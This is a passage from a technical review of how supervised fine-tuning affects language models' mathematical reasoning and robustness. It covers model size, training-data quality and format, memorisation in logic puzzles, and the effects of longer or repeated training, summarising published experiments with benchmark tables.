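| 4 to 8 billion | 13 | 2.1 points |
| About 15 billion | 4 | 1.7 points |
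| 30 to 33 billion | 6 | 2.4 points |
| 70 billion | 1 | 1.5 points |

Nearly all the improvement comes between the smallest group and the next one. Two of the five smallest models account for most of that group's drop, and one model is too few to establish what happens at 70 billion parameters. There is no trend within the Qwen3 family, since the 8-billion-parameter model did 1.8 points better on the reworded problems and the 32-billion-parameter model did 4.4 points worse.

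The effect of size is clearest in the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open models on solutions from R1, its large reasoning model. When the problems were reworded, the Qwen-based models lost 9.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.0 at 7 billion and 1.1 at 32 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama version lost only 0.3 points, less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama version. This may be another sign that the base model matters, or it may be chance. With 130 original problems, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ±7 points, and comparing each problem with its own rewordings reduces that only partly.

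### Ability that is already there

Fine-tuning may mostly bring out ability that a model acquired in pretraining, which would help explain why identical training produces such different results. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024), in which Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on only 7,500 problems and then had it write 256 solutions to each test problem. At least one solution was correct for 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. With a single attempt, the model solved 49.5% and 7.9%, respectively.

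Li, Wang and colleagues then increased the fine-tuning data to 960,000 GSM8K-style problems and 480,000 MATH-style problems, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Single-attempt accuracy rose to 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts changed little as the data grew. They conclude that the extra data made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

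This measure calls for caution because it is even more generous than Pass@20, giving the model 256 attempts at each problem, and because some correct answers come from faulty reasoning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) inspected cases in which only one of 256 attempts had reached the right answer, and estimated that 30% of those successes had unsound solutions.

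The third and more fundamental reason is that Li, Wang and colleagues measured a model they had already fine-tuned, and relied on earlier research for the claim that fine-tuning adds no ability. Their results show that increasing the training data from 7,500 problems to hundreds of thousands mainly improves reliability, but not that the first 7,500 added no ability.

Reliability could still explain much of what looks like robustness. To estimate how often the model gets a single step right, Li, Wang and colleagues assumed that a problem with $s$ steps requires $s$ independent successes:

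$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{final}} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$$

The estimated accuracy per step rose from 78.9% with 7,500 training problems to 94.2% with 960,000. This increase alone would cut the PDR for one added step from 21% to 6%, as with the imaginary solver that improved only at single steps. The actual PDR would be larger, because accuracy on the longest GSM8K problems was lower than the formula predicts.

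More data also reduced calculation errors faster than reasoning errors, such as overlooking a condition in the problem. This is consistent with the GSM-Plus finding that fine-tuning helped more with added steps than with distractors.

The same study compares base models fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The scores below are percentages after fine-tuning. Llemma is a base model pretrained extensively on mathematical text.

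| Base model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 82.6 | 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.2 | 43.7 |
| Llemma 7B | 84.2 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 88.1 | 44.9 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 90.6 | 52.8 |

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored slightly below Mistral-7B on GSM8K and below Llemma-7B on MATH. Size still mattered, especially on MATH, the harder test, where the largest LLaMA-2 led by a clear margin. On GSM8K, extensive fine-tuning reduced the gap between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models to eight points. Without fine-tuning, the gap was 43 points in the GSM-Plus study.

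### When fine-tuning adds nothing

Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google had tested the other side of this idea two years earlier. They used PaLM, a general language model, and Minerva, which they made by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. This training was more like pretraining than SFT.

Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and Minerva on the MATH training problems. PaLM's accuracy rose from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%, while Minerva's fell from 14.1% to between 12.9% and 13.4%, depending on the prompt. Minerva's accuracy fell even though they chose the version of each fine-tuned model that scored best on the test problems, which would normally inflate the result. They infer that ordinary fine-tuning becomes less useful as pretraining data get better and more varied.

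Their figures also show that Minerva's pretraining on technical text made up for its smaller size on one math benchmark but not on another. On MATH, which consists of competition problems full of notation, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1%, compared with 8.8% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On GSM8K, which consists of everyday word problems, Minerva scored 16.2% and PaLM scored 56.5%.

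The inference has limits, because Qwen3-14B was already far better than Minerva before fine-tuning and still gained 17 points on MATH-500. The training solutions probably explain the difference. Minerva trained on the short solutions that come with MATH, and Ren and colleagues found no gain for Qwen3-14B either when they fine-tuned it on short solutions written by people. A well-pretrained model may learn little from a short solution and much more from a long one that explores how to solve the problem.

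### Is robustness inherited from the base model?

Fine-tuned models might inherit robustness from their base model. Alternatively, robustness might simply follow accuracy, in which case the base model would matter only through its effect on the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On GSM-Plus, Mistral's robustness advantage over LLaMA-2 was almost the same after fine-tuning as before, which is consistent with inheritance. But Mistral was also more accurate both before and after fine-tuning, so the result fits the second explanation too.

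Pretraining can produce some robustness without fine-tuning on the task. Lewkowycz and colleagues chose 20 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had solved and changed their wording or numbers. Accuracy on the new versions was not clearly lower. This is encouraging, because choosing only problems the model had solved makes some decline likely by chance alone, but 20 problems is a very small sample.

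Newer models' results on GSM-Plus are consistent with the idea that more accurate models are also more robust. The accuracies in the next table come from *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*.

| Model | GSM8K | Altered problems | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 77.9 | 60.4 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 84.7 | 68.3 | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 67.1 | 19.6% |
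| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4 | 82.7 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.1 | 83.7 | 12.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B is more than twice the size of Qwen2.5-3B and comes from a different company, but the instruction-tuned versions of the two models have almost the same accuracy and PDR. The two largest models are also close to each other on both measures. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B is less accurate than the instruction-tuned version and has a slightly higher PDR.

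Models with narrower training break the pattern, as the 7-billion-parameter Abel did when compared with the untuned 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Kirtane and colleagues report a similar case, in which OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the chip company Nvidia, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general reasoning model, both solved about 75% of the original problems. On the reworded versions, OpenMath-Nemotron lost 11.5 points and Qwen3 lost 2.8. Accuracy gained through broad training may come with more robustness than accuracy gained through intensive practice on one kind of problem. However, the models in each pair also differ in size, so neither comparison shows that breadth of training made the difference.

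A controlled experiment could test whether a fine-tuned model's robustness follows its accuracy or is inherited from its base model. Researchers would start with base models in which accuracy and robustness don't go together, such as two that are equally accurate but lose different amounts of accuracy on altered problems. They would give each model the same training and prompts, saving checkpoints throughout, and then compare checkpoints that are equally accurate on newly written problems. If robustness follows accuracy, these checkpoints should all lose the same share of their accuracy on altered versions of the problems. If robustness is inherited, checkpoints from the more robust base model should lose less.

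Ren and colleagues have released the intermediate versions of their models, so part of this experiment would require only new tests. Their published scores already allow one comparison of models with similar accuracy in mathematics, though it covers transfer to other subjects instead of altered problems. Qwen3-14B scored 91.3% on MATH-500 after one pass through the data, about the same as Qwen3-8B after eight passes (90.1%). Their scores were also close on GPQA-Diamond (49.0% and 48.5%) and MMLU-Pro (71.2% and 69.5%), as one would expect if performance in other subjects follows accuracy in mathematics. In coding, the larger model led by 43.3% to 31.0%, but it was already eight points ahead before training, so most of that lead probably came from the base model.

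## How does the make-up of the fine-tuning data matter?

A base model can respond very differently to different training data. The GSM-Plus study couldn't isolate this effect, because its fine-tuned models also differed in answer format and training procedure. Other experiments control the data more closely by varying the quality or form of the solutions, mixing in other subjects, or adding altered problems. Most measure accuracy on new tasks, and only a few measure robustness.

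### Four training sets for one model

Ren and colleagues trained the same base models on four sets of about 20,000 examples each, on the same schedule:

- Long solutions: the mathematics problems and solutions from their comparison of model sizes. Each solution has an exploratory part and a closing summary.
- Summaries only: the same problems and closing summaries, without the exploratory part.
- Human solutions: the same problems with solutions from NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection. They are usually short, and some skip steps.
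- Countdown: long solutions by Qwen3-32B to an arithmetic game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 9 make 30, because 4 × 9 − 6 = 30.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Long solutions | Summaries only | Human solutions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 74.8 | 91.5 |
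| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 43.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 61.3 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the score on GPQA-Diamond before training is 41.8%.)

The long solutions and the summaries cover the same problems and have the same final write-ups, so comparing them isolates the effect of the exploratory part. Training on the long solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 17 points, while training on the summaries raised it by 5. On AIME, nearly all of the gain depended on the exploratory part. Summaries go straight to the right approach, so they contain no examples of how to find it when the first idea fails.

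The exploratory part also adds a lot of training text and teaches the model to write much longer answers, so the comparison can't show whether gains come from better reasoning or from the extra length. Exploration also didn't help on every task. Qwen3-8B did about equally well in coding with either set (31.0% and 31.8%), and all three models in the comparison followed instructions better after training on the summaries.

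The summaries and the human solutions cover the same problems, and neither set includes exploration. Ren and colleagues treat the difference in their results as an effect of quality. Training on poor solutions to mathematics problems can evidently make a model much worse at programming. Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 37.5% to 20.4% after training on the human solutions, but rose slightly after training on the summaries.

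However, the two sets also have different authors. Qwen3-32B wrote the summaries, and its style is probably closer to Qwen3-14B's own. Belonging to the same model family can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B comes from another developer, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 17.6% to 3.9% after fine-tuning on the human solutions but barely changed with the summaries. Language models may still find it easier to fit text by any other language model than terse human solutions.

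Countdown and the mathematics problems both came with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, so comparing them isolates the effect of the mathematical content. Training on Countdown produced about four fifths of the gain from the mathematics problems on MATH-500 and half of it on AIME, so mathematical content did make a difference, especially on the harder tests. But an arithmetic game can't teach geometry or number theory, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the training taught Qwen3-14B the procedure of trying something, checking it and going back if it fails.

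Training on long solutions to programming problems worked nearly as well on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, as training on long mathematics solutions. Qwen3-14B scored 60.3% after training on 20,480 programming solutions, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 66.9% after training on programming and 55.1% after training on mathematics. Some of these differences may be due to the programming solutions having been written by a different model, QwQ-32B, from the one that wrote the mathematics solutions.

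### Wrong solutions and unfamiliar ones

In *MuggleMath*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied which model wrote the training solutions and whether the solutions were correct. They had GPT-3.5 write new versions of the GSM8K training problems and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on solutions from different models. The fine-tuned model scored 41.6% on the GSM8K test when trained on the original problems alone, 46.7% with about 25,000 added solutions by GPT-3.5, and 56.6% with a similar number by GPT-4. Whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the questions made almost no difference.

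The researchers also compiled three sets of 20,500 solutions, which they estimated to be all correct, half correct or all wrong, and trained two models further on them. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | All correct | Half correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K | 41.6 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 46.1 |
| MuggleMath-7B | 69.8 | 67.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

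Even the wrong solutions improved the weaker model, probably because most of the steps in a wrong solution are right. But they lowered the stronger model's score by 15 points. Filtering for correct answers may therefore matter more as models improve. However, when Li, Yuan and colleagues filtered the solutions by agreement among GPT-4's answers, accuracy was generally lower for the same amount of data. They suggest that the filter removed too many questions.

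The same training set can also improve one model and harm another. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two base models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection related to the one Ren and colleagues used. On MATH problems, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 57.9% to 51.6%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 40.5% to 54.2%. Both models got worse on the AIME problems.

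Wang, Salzmann and colleagues then kept the data and changed the loss. They multiplied each token's loss by a weight $m_t$, the probability that the model had given that token before fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \pi_{\text{pre}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. A token with a probability of 0.01 initially adds over 40 times as much to the ordinary loss as a token with a probability of 0.9. With the weights, it adds only half as much as the more likely token, so training no longer pushes hardest towards the text that the model was least likely to write.

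With this change, Qwen3-8B scored 68.7% on MATH problems after training on the same examples. A variant that ignores poorly supported tokens altogether reached 71.0%. Whether the solutions harmed or helped the model therefore depended on the loss. Much of the harm seems to come from a mismatch between the solutions and the model, so low data quality may be only part of the explanation.

### Rewritten questions

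The main aim of *MuggleMath* was to find out how much a model gains from rewritten questions and extra solutions. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, which makes 624 pages a year. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rewrote each problem in five ways:

- changing the numbers
- introducing fractions or percentages
- combining it with another concept, such as how fast James writes
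- adding a condition, such as extra letters on holidays
- making the problem more complex, for example by adding more friends

Within the range tested, each doubling of the number of questions added about 6.8 points to LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K. Earlier research had estimated a gain of 6.6 points from doubling the number of questions written by people, so the rewritten questions were about as useful. Extra solutions to the same questions also helped, but LLaMA-2-7B stopped improving after three per question.

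These gains barely carried over to harder mathematics. LLaMA-2-7B solved 5.8% of a 500-problem sample of MATH after training on MATH alone. When Li, Yuan and colleagues first trained it on GSM8K and increasing amounts of rewritten GSM8K material, it solved between 5.6% and 8.4%, with no steady improvement. Training on 300,000 rewritten MATH examples raised its GSM8K score from 40.3% to 45.4%, whereas 30,000 rewritten GSM8K examples had raised it to about 57%.

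Transfer to tests that resemble GSM8K was much better. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems with varied structures, training on the rewritten GSM8K problems raised accuracy to 70.9%, from 31.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are not very far from the training data.

LLaMA-2-7B's failure to transfer to MATH looks quite different from Qwen3-14B's gains with Countdown. LLaMA-2-7B was a much weaker base model, and its training solutions were short. More rewritten shopping problems could give it practice in arithmetic, but not in the algebra or the methods of exploration that MATH problems require.

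The researchers also altered the GSM8K test problems. On problems with new numbers, LLaMA-2-7B scored 30.1% after training on GSM8K alone and 62.8% after training on the full MuggleMath data, roughly 28% and 10% lower than on the original test. On problems altered in all five ways, it scored 17.2% and 44.3%, roughly 59% and 37% lower than on the original test.

This is a much larger improvement in robustness than most in the GSM-Plus comparison. But the training data included the same five kinds of alteration, so we can't tell from this test whether the model would handle other kinds better. The scores on the second set also depend on whether its answer key is correct. Li, Yuan and colleagues estimate that only about 72% of a mixed sample of their rewritten training problems had correct solutions. If they produced the test answers in the same way, more than a quarter could be wrong.

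### Mathematics, code and conversation

Most developers want a model that can write code and hold a conversation as well as solve math problems. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, studied the effect of combining training data for all three. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on GSM8K math solutions generated by rejection sampling, programming exercises, and users' conversations with ChatGPT from the ShareGPT dataset. They varied the amount of data from each set, from 1/256 of it to all of it.

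The abilities improved at different rates. Accuracy in mathematics kept rising with more data. Conversational ability, which GPT-4 scored out of 10, appeared after about 1,000 examples and improved only slowly after that. Coding improved erratically in the two smaller models and more steadily in the largest.

Mixing the three subjects generally gave better results than training on each one alone when there was very little data, but worse results when all the data was used. Dong and colleagues suggest that examples from other subjects add useful variety when data is scarce and act as noise when it is plentiful. The next table shows the results with all the data.

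| Training | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Conversation, 7B | Maths, 33B | Code, 33B | Conversation, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each subject | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All subjects mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then conversation | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Two-stage method | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

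Mixing the mathematics data with code and conversation lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. When Dong and colleagues kept all the mathematics and code data and varied the amount of conversation data, accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. They conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio between subjects.

Coding performance fell more, but the test has only 164 problems, so a four-point difference is just six problems. One likely cause is that ShareGPT contains code in a different style from the programming exercises. Removing conversations about code and mathematics reduced the conflicts.

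Training on one subject after another caused more serious losses, because the model forgot much of what it had learned earlier. The two-stage method is meant to prevent this. The model first trains on all the mathematics and code, then on the conversations together with a small portion of the mathematics and code, in this case 1/256.

At 33 billion parameters, the two-stage method kept nearly all the accuracy in mathematics and tied for the best conversation score. The smaller model scored higher in mathematics when it trained on all the data at once (47.5%) than with the two-stage method (41.9%), so a developer who cares mainly about mathematics would have little reason to use the method at that size. Dong and colleagues tested only standard benchmarks, so it is unclear whether a more varied mixture would make performance in mathematics more robust.

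### Adding arithmetic exercises

If new numbers cause calculation errors, arithmetic practice should make a model more robust to changes in the numbers. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, tested this with about 1.3 million program-generated arithmetic exercises. They added these to Tülu 3, a public mixture of nearly a million examples of conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks, and then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

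The test used the 100 original problems in GSM-Symbolic and new versions in which only the numbers had changed.

| Training data | Original problems | New numbers | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 15.3% | 8.5% | 44.4% |
| Tülu 3 and arithmetic | 22.0% | 16.3% | 25.9% |

Gangwar and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic exercises made the model more robust to new numbers. In percentage points, however, the two losses are similar, at 6.8 and 5.7. The relative loss fell mainly because the model trained on arithmetic solved more of the original problems. The relative loss is also unstable. If the model without that training had solved 12 of the 100 originals instead of about 15, its relative loss would have been 29%. Accuracy on the new versions nearly doubled, which is a firmer result.

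The improvement was smaller on GSM-Plus, which includes many other alterations. Accuracy on the altered problems rose from 9.4% to 11.4%, and the share of accuracy lost relative to GSM8K fell from 46% to 42%. The benefit was clearest for changes to the numbers, where one would expect arithmetic to help. Arithmetic would help less with deciding whether a number belongs in the calculation.

Another of their models shows how the exercises help. In one problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages, and the model is asked for the total. Without arithmetic training, it set up the sum correctly but calculated 6 + 38 as 42. With the training, it got 44 and then the correct total of 82. Memorised sums don't seem to explain such gains. When Gangwar and colleagues removed nearly all of the GSM8K test's calculations from the exercises and retrained two models,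 the scores hardly changed.

Arithmetic exercises couldn't replace the more varied examples in Tülu 3. The exercises contained about a tenth as much text as Tülu 3, so the researchers also removed a tenth of Tülu 3 to keep the total constant. With one attempt per problem, the resulting model scored 12.6% on GSM8K, compared with 15.0% for Tülu 3 alone. Its accuracy on GSM-Plus was slightly higher, at 7.4% compared with 7.0%. This model would count as more robust by PDR, but largely because it did worse on the original problems.

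### Training on altered solutions

Developers can also alter the solutions and leave the problems as they are. Mazdarani and Toxtli (August 2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, trained models to check worked solutions to linear equations. The usual way to solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 is to start by subtracting 2x from both sides, which leads to x = −6. An altered solution might first double both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. This extra step is unnecessary but valid, and the answer is the same.

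Each solution in the test was either correct, wrong from some step onwards, or "tricky", with a wrong step but the right final answer. The models had to judge whether the final answer was correct and whether every step was valid, and identify the first error if there was one. Before training, they accepted more than 92% of the valid standard solutions but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid altered ones.

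The training set had 9,000 standard and 18,000 altered solutions. For a second version of the training, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote fuller explanations for 4,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | Steps valid? (standard) | Steps valid? (altered) | First error (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 98.2 | 54.1 | 24.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Plain | 82.1 | 69.4 | 42.9 |
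| GPT-OSS 20B | With Gemini's explanations | 89.6 | 76.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 86.5 | 52.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Plain | 78.3 | 77.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | With Gemini's explanations | 56.3 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 96.1 | 63.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Plain | 73.0 | 61.0 | 33.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | With Gemini's explanations | 98.3 | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Two thirds of the solutions contain an error, so a checker that rejected everything would score 66.7% on step validity. Before training, all three models scored lower than that on altered solutions. A checker that never reported an error would score 33.3% at locating the first error. After plain training, Phi-4-Reasoning scored barely higher because it had learned to accept almost every solution, including most of the wrong ones.

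Training on Gemini's explanations made Phi-4-Reasoning an excellent checker of both standard and altered solutions, but the same kind of training made Qwen3-14B worse at judging steps in both. Qwen3-14B did best with plain training and a majority vote over seven attempts, which raised its accuracy at locating errors to 81.7%. Mazdarani and Toxtli suggest that an explanation's value depends on how well its style suits the model, and the *PriFT* results suggest the same about solutions.

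Most of the trained versions also did worse than the untrained models on standard solutions, so greater robustness to unusual steps often came with lower ordinary accuracy. Mazdarani and Toxtli did each training run only once, and the two versions used different numbers of examples, so small differences between them mean little.

The test used the same six kinds of alteration as the training data, such as multiplying both sides by a constant or squaring them. Phi-4-Reasoning may have learned to check whether each step follows from the one before, or to recognise six new templates. Mazdarani and Toxtli note that testing kinds of alteration absent from the training data would help decide between these explanations.

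### Knights, knaves and memorised puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, come closer to separating general learning from memorised cases. Their puzzles feature knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because a knight would never call himself a knave. He is therefore a knave, so Anna's statement is true and she is a knight.

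A program can generate an enormous number of these puzzles, alter them and calculate the new answers. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. They then altered puzzles in the training set and calculated a memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{LiMem} = \mathrm{Acc} \times (1 - \mathrm{CR})$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on the original puzzles, and $\mathrm{CR}$ is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those 90 in altered form has a score of 0.45. The score measures inconsistency, so a model that is merely unreliable will also score fairly high. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is stronger evidence of memorisation.

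On puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score on the training set was about 50% for some alterations, so many of the correct answers depended on the exact puzzle. Yet the models also became better at puzzles they had never trained on. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people. As training continued, Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles, but it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved once they were altered.

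GPT-4o-mini also learned without any worked reasoning. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, it solved 52% of new puzzles, up from almost none, which memorizing answers can't explain.

Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, in which at least one person had the wrong role. Llama3-8B still improved, perhaps because many of the other roles were right. GPT-4o-mini improved only when no more than half the answers were wrong. As with the GSM8K solutions, some flawed data helped only the weaker model. GPT-4o-mini also improved when trained on worked reasoning with one wrong step per puzzle, but more slowly than with correct reasoning.

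The models were more robust to new names and reordered statements than to new claims by the characters. When the roles were reversed, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. That would be expected if the models ignored the new rule, because they would then get every character's role backwards.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. The training puzzles would have strengthened that association, since names and claims varied between puzzles but knights always told the truth. This fits the results on mathematics problems. MetaMath did well on reversed questions, which its training data included, while models trained only on solvable problems rarely detected a missing fact. Training seems to improve robustness mainly to the kinds of change in the training examples.

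The puzzle experiment doesn't show how far that robustness could extend. Adding some puzzles with lying knights to the training set might teach a model only that exception, or it might teach it to check the rules of every puzzle.

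## Does longer training help or harm?

Two experiments on mathematics found different effects from longer training. When Hosseini and colleagues kept training a model on GSM8K, it got worse at chained problems while its GSM8K score was still rising. When Ren and colleagues kept training models on long solutions, performance in other subjects fell at first and then usually rose above its starting level. The experiments used different kinds of solutions, problems and tests, so both results can be right.

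Each training step updates the model's parameters once, using a batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the update. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

### A decline that GSM8K scores don't reveal

Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma2 27B on the GSM8K training problems. One run used the human-written solutions, and the other used Gemma2's own solutions, selected by rejection sampling from ten per problem. The researchers tested checkpoints at 50, 100 and 400 steps on GSM8K and on Compositional GSM, where the answer to one problem is a number in the next.

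In both runs, accuracy on the chained problems rose for the first 100 steps but had fallen by step 400, while GSM8K accuracy kept rising. Weaker arithmetic therefore can't explain the fall. Gemma2 had probably become too specialised in GSM8K's single-question format.

Repeating the same text is a less likely cause of the decline. The self-generated set had up to ten solutions per problem, so at the same batch size the model would have seen each solution much less often, yet the decline still appeared. But the evidence comes from one model with three checkpoints. The peak could lie anywhere between 50 and 400 steps, and the number of passes over the data is unknown without the batch size.

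Hosseini and colleagues suggest that training small models on ever more data, much of it synthetic, may mainly raise scores on standard benchmarks. Their experiment only weakly supports this because it used a fairly large model and a small data set.

### Worse before better

Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B repeatedly while training it for eight passes over their 20,480 long mathematics solutions. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except in the last column.

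| Stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| Quarter of a pass | 68.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| Half a pass | 88.1 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| One pass | 90.6 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| Four passes | 94.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
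| Eight passes | 95.3 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After a quarter of a pass through the mathematics training data, the model solved fewer than half as many programming problems as before. Coding recovered quickly, but instruction following (IFEval) took more than two passes to recover. Someone who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics makes a model worse at following instructions and helps little with science. Ren and colleagues think short training explains some earlier reports of poor transfer.

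The number of passes alone isn't a reliable measure of progress. Qwen3-14B scored 41.6% on IFEval after two passes at a fifth of the usual learning rate, compared with 54.3% after a one-pass run at the usual rate, because the smaller updates had left its score in the dip.

The dip also occurs when the model is trained and tested on the same subject, so it isn't caused by trading one subject for another. Training the same model on long programming solutions lowered its coding score from 37.5% to 16.2% after half a pass through the data, before raising it to 66.9%. At the low point, its answers to programming problems averaged 29,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many were probably cut off before the program was complete.

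Scores that fall during fine-tuning do not always recover fully. IBM's open model Granite-4.1-8B fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH-500 and then rose to 92.9%, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%.

Ren and colleagues propose answer length as a rough sign of the stage a model has reached, because the longest answers tend to coincide with the worst scores. In one geometry problem, the checkpoint saved after half a pass through the training data derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly noted that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic mistake but compared its result with one from another method, found the faulty step and corrected it.

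### More passes or more examples?

Longer training could help because it adds more updates or because it repeats the same examples. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of Qwen3-14B, each with 640 steps.

| Examples | Batch size | Passes | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
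| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

Training for eight passes over 2,500 examples gave AIME scores almost 14 points higher than training for one pass over 20,000, even though both runs processed the same amount of text. The single pass took 640 small steps, but its scores were nearly the same as those from the first pass of the main run, which took 80 large steps. Without repeated examples, then, making eight times as many updates seems to have made little difference.

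The run with 20,000 examples and eight passes did best on all four tests. The researchers credit the greater variety of examples, but that run also processed eight times as much text as the other two.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) took repetition much further. They trained three base models on long solutions covering mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. Every run had 51,200 updates with one example each, so more passes meant fewer different examples. The table shows average percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

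| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did more than twice as well after training on 400 examples repeated 128 times as after training on 51,200 examples used once. If anything, the comparison favoured the single pass, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for it.

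At least on GPQA, most of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 244 of 792 answers within the 30,000-token limit, and 105 of those were correct. After 16 passes, it finished 781, of which 317 were correct. The share of finished answers that were correct barely changed, from 43% to 41%. The model's reasoning may also have improved somewhat, since the answers it finished after one pass were probably to easier questions.

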